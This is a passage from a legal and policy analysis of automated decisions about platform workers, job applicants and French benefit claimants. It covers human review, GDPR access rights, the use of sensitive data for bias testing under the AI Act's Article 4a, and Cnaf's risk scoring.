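The experts argued that there were few enough deactivations for staff to have dealt with every case. They counted 3,768 between March and December 2022. Inspectors found 6,369 for the whole year, almost 40% more per day, along with 53,861 temporary blocks. The authority thought these figures undermined the experts' argument. Its objection is not very strong, since blocks and deactivations together come to about 165 a day, which a reasonably large team could review.

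The authority's other, much better objection is that the experts had searched only for records containing an operator's email address. Their search could not have found an account that the software had closed by itself, so it was bound to make it look as if people had closed them all.

Some of Foodinho's rules also left reviewers little to decide. For example, if a rider booked slots on two different days in less than a second, the company treated this as evidence of a bot. An operator can confirm the times but will rarely have a reason to disagree with that conclusion. The company offered no evidence that its manual checks made a real difference to the decision.

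A low rate of corrections may mean that reviewers are careless or that the software makes few mistakes. Suppose software flags 1,000 drivers for fraud and reviewers clear 20 of them. The reviewers may have caught every mistake if the software was wrong about 20 drivers, but they missed at least 180 if it was wrong about 200. To tell the difference, the platform would need a second team to examine a random sample of the cases without seeing the first decision. It should also compare the results by group, because reviewers may believe some drivers more readily than others.

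Austria's experience gives some reason to expect more disagreement when people judge for themselves. Counsellors there disagreed with early scores in one case out of four, although a person's chance of finding work is a vaguer question than whether someone used two accounts at once. A platform whose reviewers almost never disagree with the software should be able to explain why.

Even a careful reviewer would miss most of the prejudice in the example with the 4.60 threshold. Each minority driver below the threshold does have a low average, and the effect of prejudice is spread over hundreds of trips. Only a comparison between groups would show that minority drivers' ratings as a whole are 0.05 stars too low. Human review and statistical checks therefore deal with different problems, and the Garante was right to order both.

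The EU's Platform Work Directive, published two days before the second Foodinho decision, also combines them. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms must also evaluate, at least every two years, how their automated systems affect workers, including equal treatment where relevant. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law.

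### Proposed limits on access requests

The Commission's proposed reform of the GDPR could make cases like the Amsterdam ones harder to bring. As Turki explains, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec examined, in a study for the European Trade Union Institute, how four successful workplace cases, including those against Uber and Ola, might have gone under the new wording.

They saw two main dangers for the drivers. Uber could have resisted the access requests by arguing that the drivers wanted evidence for an employment dispute rather than to protect their data. The drivers might then have needed more precise requests, or a lawyer, to obtain information that Uber already held. The looser test of necessity for contracts would also have made it easier for Uber to defend its automated fraud detection.

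The study is a legal thought experiment by an institute that represents one side in these disputes, and a court might have interpreted the new wording more generously. The drivers had a good answer to the first argument, since finding out how software uses your data to make decisions about you is a data protection purpose, but they would have had to give that answer before seeing the data. The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment of the package.

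The proposal would also change a rule that helps workers. In 2023 the CJEU held that a patient could obtain a first copy of his medical records free of charge even though he wanted to sue his dentist. A company can already refuse requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive", but it must prove that they are. Under the Council's narrower June draft, a driver who asks for his file after losing his account should normally be safe from refusal, although Uber could still argue over the draft's wording on court proceedings.

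The CJEU has meanwhile ruled on abuse under the existing rules. Its judgment of 19 March 2026 in *Brillen Rottler*, a German case, dealt with abusive access requests and the right to compensation (Digital Policy Alert, *Court of Justice of European Union issued judgment clarifying abusive data access*, 2026). A man subscribed to an optician's newsletter, asked for his data soon afterwards and claimed compensation when the company refused. His situation was very different from that of a driver trying to find out why he lost his income. Legislators have to find a way to stop people from making requests only to provoke a refusal, without giving employers an excuse to refuse everyone who might sue them.

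Restrictions on access requests would affect some cases more than others. The Garante inspected Foodinho and Deliveroo using its own powers, which do not depend on a worker's reasons for requesting data, and the LDH could still complain to a regulator. But regulators cannot inspect every platform, and workers often first learn through access requests that they have something to complain about. Access requests are also the main way for a union to collect evidence without waiting for an authority to act, which took six years in the French drivers' case.

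### Automated recruitment in 2027

Job applicants are in a weaker position than drivers. They usually have one brief contact with an employer and do not know the other applicants. They may also never learn that software rejected them, whereas a driver at least notices when the app stops working.

In November 2026 the EDPB chose automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its next joint enforcement action. National authorities that choose to take part will begin during 2027. They will examine tools that screen candidates, including AI systems, and check whether employers respect Article 22 and the related right of access.

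The announcement does not mention discrimination as a subject of the action. Authorities could still ask employers how often recruiters overrule a tool and whether it rejects more applicants from some groups. The answers would provide much of the evidence missing from the platform cases. If authorities check only whether a recruiter approved each rejection, an employer could pass with a tool that rejects one group far more often than another. People who never saw the job advertisement will not appear in the employer's figures.

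## Sensitive data: removing it from models, and collecting it to test for bias

Employers that screen applicants with software seldom know how many people it rejects from each ethnic group, because they do not know the applicants' ethnic origin. This is partly because Article 9 of the GDPR restricts data on ethnic origin, health, religion and similar matters so tightly that many organisations avoid holding it. Their models can still treat groups unequally without this data, and nobody then has the figures to prove it. Since July 2026, the EU's AI Act has let organisations use sensitive data to look for such bias, under strict conditions.

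### Why sensitive data got special rules

In 1973 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a resolution on electronic data banks in the private sector. It recommended that companies should generally not record details of people's intimate private lives or information that "might lead to unfair discrimination", and should not pass on any such information they did record. Such records had already caused harm in Europe during the Second World War, when Dutch population registers that included religion helped the German occupiers find Jews.

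The Council of Europe turned the recommendation into a binding rule in 1981. Its data protection treaty, Convention 108, bans the automatic processing of data on racial origin, political opinions, religion, health, sexual life and criminal convictions unless national law provides appropriate safeguards. The EU adopted a similar ban in its 1995 directive and again in Article 9 of the GDPR.

Preventing discrimination was therefore one of the original reasons for the special rules on sensitive data. Withholding a person's religion, for example, mostly prevents a clerk who reads their file from holding it against them. It is much less effective with a model that compares thousands of files and detects what the people in them have in common.

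### Deleting gender from the Adult income data

*A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when a developer deletes the sensitive variable. It used the Adult income data, 1994 US census records that researchers often use in fairness experiments. The data describe about 48,000 people with 14 variables, and the task is to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Banks use similar methods to predict who will repay a loan.

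The researchers compared women with men using disparate impact, the ratio that came to 0.70 in the invented loan example. In the data themselves, about 11% of women and 30% of men had the higher income, a ratio of 0.36. The ratio for people who were not white was 0.60.

They then trained four kinds of model on all the variables. All four made the gender gap wider than it was in the data. The models missed many people with high incomes, and missed women more often than men.

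Next, they removed gender and retrained three of the models, testing each on ten different portions of the data. Both the disparate impact and the accuracy "remained almost unchanged", probably because the other variables contained enough information about gender to replace it. The census data include occupation, weekly hours and marital status, which all differ between men and women. Training on equal numbers of men and women did not help either.

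Besse and colleagues say the GDPR recommends deletion, which is not quite right, because sex is not a special category and no article calls for its removal from models. The result matters more for ethnic origin, which Article 9 usually keeps out of models, but they tested deletion only for gender. They also used a single, old American dataset. Deletion may work better where the remaining variables are weak predictors of group membership.

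A second experiment, at least as important for the law, changed each person's gender and compared the models' predictions. This is the same method as submitting two applications that differ only in the protected characteristic, which French courts accept as evidence of discrimination. The test found no discrimination where the other variables had already captured gender. The method worked against Svea Ekonomi, whose formula gave points for sex and language directly, but it can miss discrimination through other variables. Explanations of credit decisions have the same limit. A woman may learn that being a man would have made no difference, even if the model rejects far more women than men.

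Researchers also built a model designed to pass individual tests for bias. It calculates each person's result twice, once as a man and once as a woman, and gives them the better of the two. The model passes every such test, yet the gap between women and men hardly changed.

The only simple remedy that worked well was to set a lower threshold for women. This raised the ratio to about 0.8 with a reasonable loss of accuracy, but the model now wrongly predicted a high income for many more women, which for a lender would mean more defaults. The method also requires knowing each person's gender when the decision is made, and a man just below the men's threshold could complain of direct discrimination.

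In an experiment with data on American college admissions, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (*Algorithmic Fairness*, 2018) found that letting a model use race could improve both its predictions and the position of Black applicants. This is another reason to doubt that sensitive data should be removed from models. Austria's employment service made a similar argument for keeping sex in its formula.

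### How a postcode restores ethnic origin

Suppose a lender trains a model on 2,000 past decisions by its staff, 1,000 about applicants from an ethnic majority and 1,000 about applicants from a minority. The applicants live in two districts. The north has 800 of the majority applicants and 200 of the minority applicants, and the south has the other 200 majority and 800 minority applicants. The staff were prejudiced, and in both districts they approved 70% of majority applicants and 40% of minority applicants.

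The model approves an applicant if the staff would more likely than not have done so. If it can see ethnic origin, it approves the whole majority and none of the minority. The lender notices this and deletes the variable. The model now sees only districts. In the north, staff approved 560 majority and 80 minority applicants, or 64% of the total. In the south they approved 140 and 320, or 46%. So the model approves everyone in the north and nobody in the south:

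| Data the model uses | Majority approved | Minority approved | Agreement with past decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic origin and district | 100% | 0% | 65% |
| District only | 80% | 20% | 59% |
| Neither | 100% | 100% | 55% |

When the model uses only the applicant's district, it approves minority applicants at a quarter of the majority's rate. The prejudiced staff whose decisions it learned from had approved them at 57% of the majority's rate, so the model discriminates more than they did. It turns a moderate difference in probability into a yes or a no, much as drivers can lose their accounts under a rating threshold when their averages are only slightly lower.

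In this example, the district is related to the staff's decisions only through ethnic origin. Including it still raises the model's agreement with those decisions from 55% to 59%, so minimisation would not exclude it if the lender's purpose is accurate prediction.

Removing the district would solve the problem here, but real models use dozens of variables, and weak clues add up. The district identifies an applicant's group correctly 80% of the time. Suppose first names are equally accurate, and that the two clues are independent within each group. Both clues then point to the same group for 68% of applicants, and that group is correct for 94% of them. A developer who checks each variable separately could approve both and miss how accurately they identify the group together.

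Something similar happened at DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants. It checked whether students who claimed the higher grant for living away from home really lived away from home, and chose whom to check partly by type of education, age and the distance to their parents' address. Ethnic origin was not one of the criteria. In 2024 the foundation Algorithm Audit compared the selections with group statistics on origin from the national statistics office and found that DUO had selected students with a non-European migration background disproportionately often.

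### Who loses when a model uses less data

Besides deleting a sensitive variable, a developer can minimise data by keeping fewer records or fewer details about each person. In experiments on bank data by Ganesh and colleagues, a small part of the dataset was enough for a fairly accurate model. But when they ran their best method five times with different random settings, removing three quarters of the data each time, any two runs shared at most about a quarter of the data they kept. Since several quite different sets would do, a bank cannot easily show that a particular one is necessary, and a regulator who prefers one needs a reason other than accuracy.

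A smaller dataset did not reliably protect the people in it either. After the researchers removed about 80% of the data from a collection of handwritten digits, an attacker with the original images could still match nearly all of them to the reduced versions. When the researchers changed the method to remove identifying details first, the risk fell by more than half for the same loss of accuracy.

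Ganesh and colleagues also warn that minimisation tends to remove data resembling the majority, which leaves people from minorities more exposed. A model needs a limited number of examples of common cases, while data about unusual people remains useful and stays in the dataset. The researchers did not test this and suggest it as a subject for future work.

The opposite problem is that discarding data can make a model less accurate for small groups. In an invented example, a lender has records on 9,500 majority and 500 minority borrowers and discards nine tenths of each, leaving 950 and 50. The error rate rises from 10% to 10.5% for the majority and from 15% to 25% for the minority. The overall error rate rises only from about 10.3% to 11.2%, so a lender that tolerates a loss of one percentage point will conclude that it did not need the discarded data.

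This worry has some experimental support. Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, reduced the data available to recommender systems. The average loss of quality was often small, but some users lost much more than others. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) separated the causes of unequal errors in predictions of income, deaths in hospital and book reviews. They found that collecting more data could often reduce the inequality without making the model less accurate overall.

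Extra records help when a model makes mistakes about a group because the training data includes too few of that group's members. But if the past decisions were prejudiced, as in the example with two districts, training on another 100,000 of them would only make the model reproduce the prejudice more precisely.

Biega and Finck describe a conflict between minimisation and fairness, because a controller may need more data to serve a small group properly or to find out whether it does. The controller can reduce this conflict by including fairness in its stated purpose. If a lender's stated purpose is to predict repayment with similar error rates for each group, data that serve this aim are no longer superfluous. The lender would also have to measure those error rates.

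### Patterns learned from other people

The rights in the GDPR do little about a pattern once a model has learned it. Suppose a credit agency has records of 5,000 borrowers in one postcode, 300 of whom defaulted, and deducts points from applicants who live there because of the 6% default rate. A woman there who always repaid her loans objects to the use of her data, and the agency deletes her record. The rate is now 300 out of 4,999, or 6.001%. Her neighbours lose the same number of points as before, and so does she when she next applies for a loan.

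She can obtain her score because it is personal data about her, but the deduction is calculated from data about thousands of other people and describes a postcode. Similarly, in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a foreign mother could have had every error in her file corrected without changing the points the system gave her for not being Dutch.

Whether a whole model counts as personal data depends on what someone can get out of it. In a December 2024 opinion, the EDPB said that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A developer who claims that a model is anonymous must show that the chance of extracting people's data from it, or obtaining their data by querying it, is insignificant. A large language model that sometimes repeats passages from its training data may fail this test, while a scoring formula with 30 weights will usually pass.

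If a model is anonymous, the right of access does not cover the weights themselves, and erasing the training records leaves the weights unchanged. The EDPB accepted that, in principle, unlawful use of data in training need not make later use of a truly anonymous model unlawful. The GDPR still applies whenever someone enters an applicant's data, so a lender must have a lawful basis and comply with Article 22. The EDPB also considers that an authority that finds unlawful training may order the deletion of the model itself where that is proportionate, which is a stronger remedy than any individual has.

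### Why Article 9 can stop an employer from checking its hiring tool

To find a pattern that harms a group, auditors have to know who belongs to it. *Auditing Algorithms* (Galdon Clavell et al., 2020) describes an audit of a wellbeing app for the Spanish company Telefónica. To comply with data minimisation, the app did not collect its users' gender, age, race or religion, so the auditors had to rely on interviews with developers and on users' comments in the app store. They could identify where discrimination was possible but could not measure it.

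Article 9 makes it hard for an employer to obtain the ethnicity data it needs to check a hiring tool for bias. Explicit consent is the obvious exception, but applicants must be free to refuse, and someone who wants a job may not feel free to. The employer can send the question separately and promise that recruiters will not see the answer, but many applicants will then ignore the question.

The missing answers can make the test unreliable. Suppose the tool screens 900 majority and 100 minority applicants, and selects 40% of the first group and 25% of the second for an interview. With everyone's data, the gap of 15 percentage points is more than three times its standard error and is very unlikely to be due to chance. If only 30% of each group answers, the employer has data on 270 and 30 people, and the same gap is less than twice its standard error, which makes it harder to rule out chance.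 This assumes that the people who answer are typical of their group, which they may not be.

The employer could instead guess ethnic origin from names or photographs. This probably doesn't avoid Article 9, since the CJEU held in a Lithuanian case in 2022 that data from which someone can deduce a person's sexual orientation are special category data. Wrong guesses also hide part of the gap. In the loan example, with approval rates of 60% and 42%, suppose the lender guesses correctly for 80% of each group. The approval rate is then 56.4% among the people it classes as group A and 45.6% among those it classes as group B, so the ratio appears to be 0.81 when it is really 0.70.

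The remaining exceptions, for substantial public interests or for research and statistics, require an EU or national law. The United Kingdom has such a law for monitoring equality, but most EU countries have had no comparable law for testing AI. *Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence* (2023), by the Dutch legal scholars Marvin van Bekkum and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, concludes that the GDPR does forbid many organisations from using special category data to test AI for discrimination. The paper gives arguments for and against a new exception. The main argument in favour is that organisations need the data to find and correct discrimination. Against this, storing people's ethnic origin or religion interferes with their privacy even if nobody misuses the data, hackers may steal it, and an organisation may use it for other purposes.

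Some lawyers see no need for a new exception. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, raises the possibility that the existing exception for substantial public interest already covers bias testing. Recital 70 of the original AI Act also classified such testing as a substantial public interest. But this exception depends on a law with specific safeguards, so an employer could not invoke it just because its aim was good.

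In practice, Algorithm Audit could show what happened at DUO without giving the agency a list of students' origins, because the statistics office already held the data and supplied results for groups. This intrudes far less on privacy than having thousands of companies build their own files on ethnic origin. The approach works best in countries whose statistics offices hold such data, and for organisations large enough to yield meaningful totals. Official registers often contain a parent's country of birth, but not religion, sexual orientation or ethnic origin as people experience it.

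### Who may use Article 4a of the AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and generally treats those used for recruitment, creditworthiness and access to public benefits as "high-risk". As adopted in 2024, the Act requires providers, the companies that develop a system and put it on the market, to examine their training and testing data for bias. Article 10(5) allowed them to use special category data to do so. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) analysed both this duty and the exception.

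The old exception did not cover deployers, the organisations that use a system. This was awkward for recruitment, because a software company that sells a hiring tool may never meet the applicants, and the employer that does meet them could not rely on the exception.

The EU replaced Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a before the old rule had begun to apply. The change was part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is separate from the unfinished reform of the GDPR. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives 8 July 2026 as the adoption date and 27 July as the date of entry into force.

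The text, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*, keeps the exception for providers of high-risk systems. It also extends the exception to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. These added groups may use it for biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits.

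In both parts the processing must be "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. An employer that suspects its tool of rejecting ethnic minorities can ask about ethnic origin, but it would struggle to justify also asking about trade union membership. It should also use a sample if that is enough. In the example above, 1,000 applicants were enough to detect a gap of 15 points, so an employer with 200,000 applicants could not easily defend collecting everyone's data to look for a gap that size. Detecting smaller gaps, or gaps that affect smaller groups, requires a larger sample.

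Six conditions apply to everyone who uses the exception:

| Condition in Article 4a | What it means for an employer testing a hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively | It must first consider, for example, group figures from a statistics office |
| Technical limits on reuse, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation | The test file should contain codes instead of names, and the recruitment system should have no link to it |
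| Strict, documented control of access | Only named staff with a duty of confidentiality may open the file |
| No transfer to other parties and no access by them | It may not share the file with the tool's seller or a partner company |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | It cannot keep the file in case it proves useful later |
| A written record of why these data were strictly necessary and why other data would not do | A regulator can demand this explanation |

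Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate real ones. They can show whether a tool reacts to a foreign-sounding name, but they will reproduce a disparity among real applicants only if they were built from data that included ethnic origin. So the first condition will rule out using sensitive data in some tests but not others.

The ban on access by other parties protects applicants, but it may also obstruct independent audits and leave employers to check their own systems for bias. An outside researcher is clearly another party. A consultancy that works only on the employer's instructions might count as part of the employer's own processing, though the text is unclear on this.

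Early deletion also means that the individual data may be gone if a rejected applicant sues two years later. The employer can keep aggregate figures such as "25% of minority applicants invited", which identify nobody if the groups are large enough. When it retrains the tool, it will also need new data to check whether the bias has come back.

The exception lifts only the ban in Article 9. IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, written about the old version, points out that the GDPR's usual requirements, such as data security and minimisation, continue to apply. The employer still needs a lawful basis, must tell applicants what it is doing and may need an impact assessment.

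The employer may ask people for their ethnic origin, infer it or use data it already holds, but Article 4a does not require anyone to answer, and the problem with small samples remains.

### Is the wider exception worth the risk?

In January 2026, while the legislators were still negotiating, the EDPB and the EDPS, the authority that supervises the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion. They supported the general aim of making the AI Act easier to apply. According to Mondaq, they wanted organisations to use special category data for bias testing only where strictly necessary, and only where the risk of adverse effects from bias was sufficiently serious.

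The final text meets the first demand for everyone but only partly meets the second. The harm must be likely and must concern safety, fundamental rights or prohibited discrimination, which excludes trivial differences such as a music app recommending slightly worse songs to one group. But the text does not say how serious the harm must be, and a company can describe almost any unequal treatment as a negative effect on fundamental rights.

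People with disabilities have particular reason to be cautious. An employer that tests for disability bias has to process detailed health data, because a video interview tool that works for someone in a wheelchair may fail someone with a speech impairment. Few applicants will have any one condition, so even strict pseudonymisation may not stop colleagues from recognising them. They may also fear that the employer will use the information to reject them, which the 1973 rule was meant to prevent. Yet without a test, a tool could reject nearly everyone with a speech impairment and nobody would notice.

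The extension to ordinary systems is the hardest part to judge. It allows companies to collect ethnic or health data for a very large number of products, more than regulators can inspect, and each new file is another target for theft. But a system outside the high-risk list can still discriminate, and often only the deployer can measure the results. The six conditions would prevent most foreseeable misuse if companies followed them. That depends on enforcement by data protection authorities, which may learn of a test file only after a leak.

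A bigger weakness is that most organisations can choose not to test for bias, because the wider part of Article 4a expressly creates no obligation to do so. Providers of high-risk systems have a duty to examine their data for bias, but the same package of amendments postponed most of the duties for those systems. A company that never tested can say it did not know about a disparity, whereas one that discovered it has to correct it or explain to a court why it did nothing. Not knowing does not excuse indirect discrimination, but the rejected applicants are unlikely to find out about it.

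Regulators could change this balance with orders like the one to Foodinho, to check customer ratings for discriminatory use. Such an order is easier to carry out if the law permits the use of data on ethnic origin. However, Article 4a covers only AI systems. Foodinho's score was a weighted sum, and if people chose the weights without any machine learning, it may fall outside the definition of an AI system. A manager's decision to reject applicants by hand would also fall outside Article 4a, although a comparison by ethnic group would be just as useful there.

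The scope of "correction" is also unclear. A developer who uses data on ethnic origin to rebalance a training set and then deletes those data fits the text well. A lender applying a different threshold to each ethnic group would need such data for every new application, which is hard to reconcile with deleting them once the bias has gone. The different thresholds would probably also be direct discrimination.

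### Where the GDPR reform stands

The wider reform of the GDPR deals with a different problem. AI developers who copy large parts of the internet inevitably collect statements about people's illnesses, religion and sex lives. Article 9 forbids processing these data unless an exception applies, even though the developers do not need them for any particular purpose.

The Commission proposed an exception in November 2025, and the member states kept a stricter version. The 22 June draft of the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) limits it to sensitive data that remain in a dataset or model incidentally. The developer must have taken steps to avoid such data, for instance by filtering them out during collection, and must remove any it discovers. If removal is technically impossible or would take a clearly disproportionate effort, such as rebuilding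 the model, the developer must stop the data from influencing outputs or reaching third parties. The exception does not cover sensitive data that users enter into the system.

KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes essentially the same rule in the position the member states agreed on 21 October 2026. The rule would not help an employer test a hiring tool for bias, because an employer that asks about ethnic origin does so on purpose. The June draft expressly leaves bias testing to existing exceptions and to the AI Act.

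According to comments circulated by the Council of the EU, Latvia objected during the negotiations that an exception for a single technology would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. The objection has some force, because a company that builds a conventional database from the same web pages would still have to comply with the full ban.

Filtering can also harm minorities. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined a well-known collection of web pages for training language models, whose makers had used a list of banned words to remove obscene pages. The filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and about 6% of those in white American English, and it was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people. A crude filter for sensitive personal data could have a similar effect. If a developer discards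 every page on which someone discusses being Muslim or having a disability, the model will learn about Muslims and disabled people mostly from what others write.

A second change to Article 9 in the June draft would allow the use of biometric data, such as a face or fingerprint, to confirm a person's identity if that person has sole control of the data, for example because the data stay on their phone. This could give Foodinho a lawful way to use facial recognition on its riders again, but only with a system that meets this condition.

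The most contested change concerns ordinary personal data. The Commission wanted an article stating that developers may rely on legitimate interests to train and operate AI. In April 2026 the member states opposed it, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* treated the matter as closed. Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note of 11 June by the presidency that led the talks, justified leaving the article out on the grounds that singling out one lawful basis for one technology could suggest that that basis ranked above the others and could prejudge the balancing of interests in individual cases. By October the member states had put a version of the article back as Article 88bis.

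noyb's *AI* (2026), from the privacy organisation founded by Max Schrems, called the result "digital expropriation". It argues that companies' interests would automatically prevail, and that the safeguards in the article merely repeat existing duties. KIberblick reads the text differently. Because the article refers to the ordinary legitimate interests basis, developers would still have to weigh their interests against people's rights. The second reading fits the wording better, but a regulator would find it harder to argue that a developer had no legitimate interest at all.

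The balancing test could even help against discrimination. The June draft's explanatory text cites detecting and removing bias as one benefit that counts in the developer's favour, so a developer who tests a model for unequal results would have a better case than one who doesn't. But such text only guides interpretation, and developers could claim the benefit without publishing any results.

A new rule on pseudonymised data might have larger effects on bias testing. KIberblick explains that, under the October text, such data would not be personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people in it. An independent researcher could then compare applicants' results by ethnic group without coming under Article 9. A company that trains a scoring model on pseudonymised health data it receives could also fall outside Article 9, and the people later scored would have no say in how the model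 was trained. A contractor working on behalf of the company that supplied the data would remain under the GDPR.

None of this is law yet. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and the European Parliament is expected to settle its own in February 2027 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). In June, a joint draft by two parliamentary committees largely preserved the safeguards for people's rights and automated decisions (MLex, 2026, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*). *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described the political groups as still far apart in October. Once Parliament has a position, it must agree on a common text with the Council and the Commission, including on the proposed changes to automated decisions and access requests.

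## France's risk score for family benefit claimants

France's family benefits agency, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf), scores 13.8 million households every month to help its local offices choose whom to check for overpaid benefits. These households include nearly half the country's population. When Cnaf rebuilt the score for 2026, it excluded gender, nationality and address from the start. Deleting gender from a model had changed almost nothing in the experiment on American census data, and single parents and people on low incomes still get the highest Cnaf scores far more often than others. Twenty-five organisations want the Conseil d'État to end the scoring.

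### What the score predicts

The local offices pay family allowances, housing aid, a minimum income called RSA and a benefit for low-wage workers. The amounts depend largely on what claimants declare about their income, household and housing, and the rules are complicated, so mistakes are common. According to Cnaf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), the score estimates the risk that a household has received at least €600 too much over at least six months. It does not target fraud, which requires intent. In 2024 only 7% of the checks it triggered ended in a finding of fraud.

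Cnaf checks 6,000 randomly chosen files every year, and it built the new model on two years of these checks. Of the 12,000 files, 18% contained an overpayment of this kind. Choosing files at random avoids the bias found in the results of targeted checks. Cnaf also leaves the model unchanged for several years, so the checks it triggers do not influence later scores.

The model is a logistic regression, like the Austrian employment service's. According to Couturier's 2024 parliamentary question, *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*, an older version added up coefficients between −0.81 and +0.89 and converted the total into a score between 0 and 1.

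In 2024, 92% of the 31.5 million checks were automatic corrections based on other agencies' data. The risk score led to 166,000 checks, less than 1% of the total, but these included nearly half of the on-site checks, the most intrusive kind.

### The criteria published in 2026

Cnaf had long refused to release the code of the version in use, but on 15 January 2026 it published the code of the new version, as La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) acknowledged. The new score combines a model with 17 criteria for the months before March 2025 and a model with 11 criteria for the months after the change made then. Since that month, claimants throughout France have received declarations for RSA and the in-work benefit with most of their income already filled in, which should prevent many mistakes. From March 2027 only the 11-criteria model will remain.

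The table gives odds ratios for most of the criteria. The odds are the chance of an overpayment divided by the chance of none, and a ratio of 2 means the odds are twice those of a reference household.

| Criterion | Before pre-filling | After pre-filling |
|---|---|---|
| Partner without a job | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Both partners working | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Child over 19 at home | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| A guardian manages the file | 0.3 | 0.3 |
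| Total benefits of €200–1,400 / over €1,400 a month | 1.5 / 1.9 | 1.8 / 2.9 |
| In-work benefit under €150 / €150–250 / over €250 a month | 1.2 / 1.9 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.0 / 2.6 |
| Receives RSA | 1.2 to 1.8 | Not used |
| RSA entitlement changed once / more often in two years | 1.1 / 1.3 | 1.5 / 1.8 |
| Income at least twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Recent change in self-employment / any self-employment | 1.8 | 1.8 |
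| Repeatedly corrected pre-filled income downwards, without verification | Not used | 2.9 |

Both models also include student housing and childcare benefit. The first adds the children's occupations, family allowances, a supplement for larger families, maintenance payments, certain adjustments to income, and support plans for people on RSA.

Cnaf kept a sensitive variable only if the benefit rules could explain why it was linked to overpayments. A child's age met this condition, because a child who earns more than 55% of the minimum wage no longer counts as dependent, and parents may forget to report the job. Gender and address did not meet it. Nationality could have, since foreigners must satisfy extra conditions, but Cnaf considered it too sensitive. Cnaf also excluded logins to its website, contacts with the office and earlier checks or disputes. It allowed disability benefits in principle,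 but they dropped out during the statistical selection.

For example, a single mother might earn slightly less than the minimum wage, receive €300 a month in in-work benefit and €700 in benefits altogether, and have had one change in her RSA entitlement in the past two years. The newer model's formula doesn't include sex or single parenthood, but her odds would be 1.8 × 2.6 × 1.5, or about 7 times those of the reference household. A couple who both work, earn more than twice the minimum wage and receive €150 a month would have 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32 times the reference odds. If the reference household had a 5% risk (an invented figure), the mother's risk would be 27% and the couple's under 2%.

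### Who gets checked

Unlike most employers, Cnaf already holds much of the data it needs to test for bias, including nationality, which it uses to determine who qualifies for benefits. In October 2025 its statistics department compared all claimant households with the highest 5% of scores under the previous model, from 2018, and with the checks that this model led to in 2024. It gave the results to an ethics committee that Cnaf had set up that year. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en réplique*, a court brief of December 2025, reproduces many of them:

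| Households | Share of all claimants | Share of the highest 5% of scores | Share of checks from the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single parents | 16% | 43% | 49% |
| Single mothers | 14% | 40% | 45% |
| Single fathers | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| Receiving RSA | 13% | 49% | 51% |
| Receiving in-work benefit | 33% | 56% | 56% |
| Three or more children | 11% | 19% | 24% |
| Receiving the allowance for a disabled child | 3.1% | 5.1% | 5.9% |
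| One adult, a foreign national | 8% | 21% | 23% |
| Two adults, both French | 29% | 16% | 17% |

Based on these shares and the 166,000 checks in 2024, the score led to checks on about 3.7% of single-parent households and 0.7% of all others. Single parents were therefore about five times as likely to be checked this way.

Single parents do make more mistakes of the kind Cnaf is looking for. In the random checks, 31% of single-parent households had a long and large overpayment, according to Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025). Since the average for all claimants was 18%, the rate for other households must have been about 15.5%. Single parents' risk was therefore twice as high, but they had five times as many checks. The gap in checks is larger than the gap in risk because offices start with the highest scores, where single parents are most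 concentrated, making up 49% of the top 1%.

The working group pointed out that this concentration would fall if offices checked more households further down the list. If they checked the top 5%, single parents' share of checks would drop to between 40% and 43%. But that would mean 690,000 checks, and the proportion of single-parent households checked would rise from 3.7% in 2024 to about 13%.

### The challenge before the Conseil d'État

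On 15 October 2024, the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net went to court with 14 other organisations, including Amnesty International France and the disability association APF France handicap. La Quadrature du Net's *Application instituting proceedings* (2024) challenges Cnaf's refusal in September 2024 to abandon the score. In November 2025, ten more organisations, including trade unions and European digital rights groups, joined the case in support.

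The Syndicat des avocats de France expected a public hearing in spring 2026 (*Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF*, 2026). It is unclear whether the hearing took place, and there was no known judgment or referral to the CJEU by early December. Cnaf continued to promote the score, presenting the new version in an April 2026 press kit as a more transparent way to target checks.

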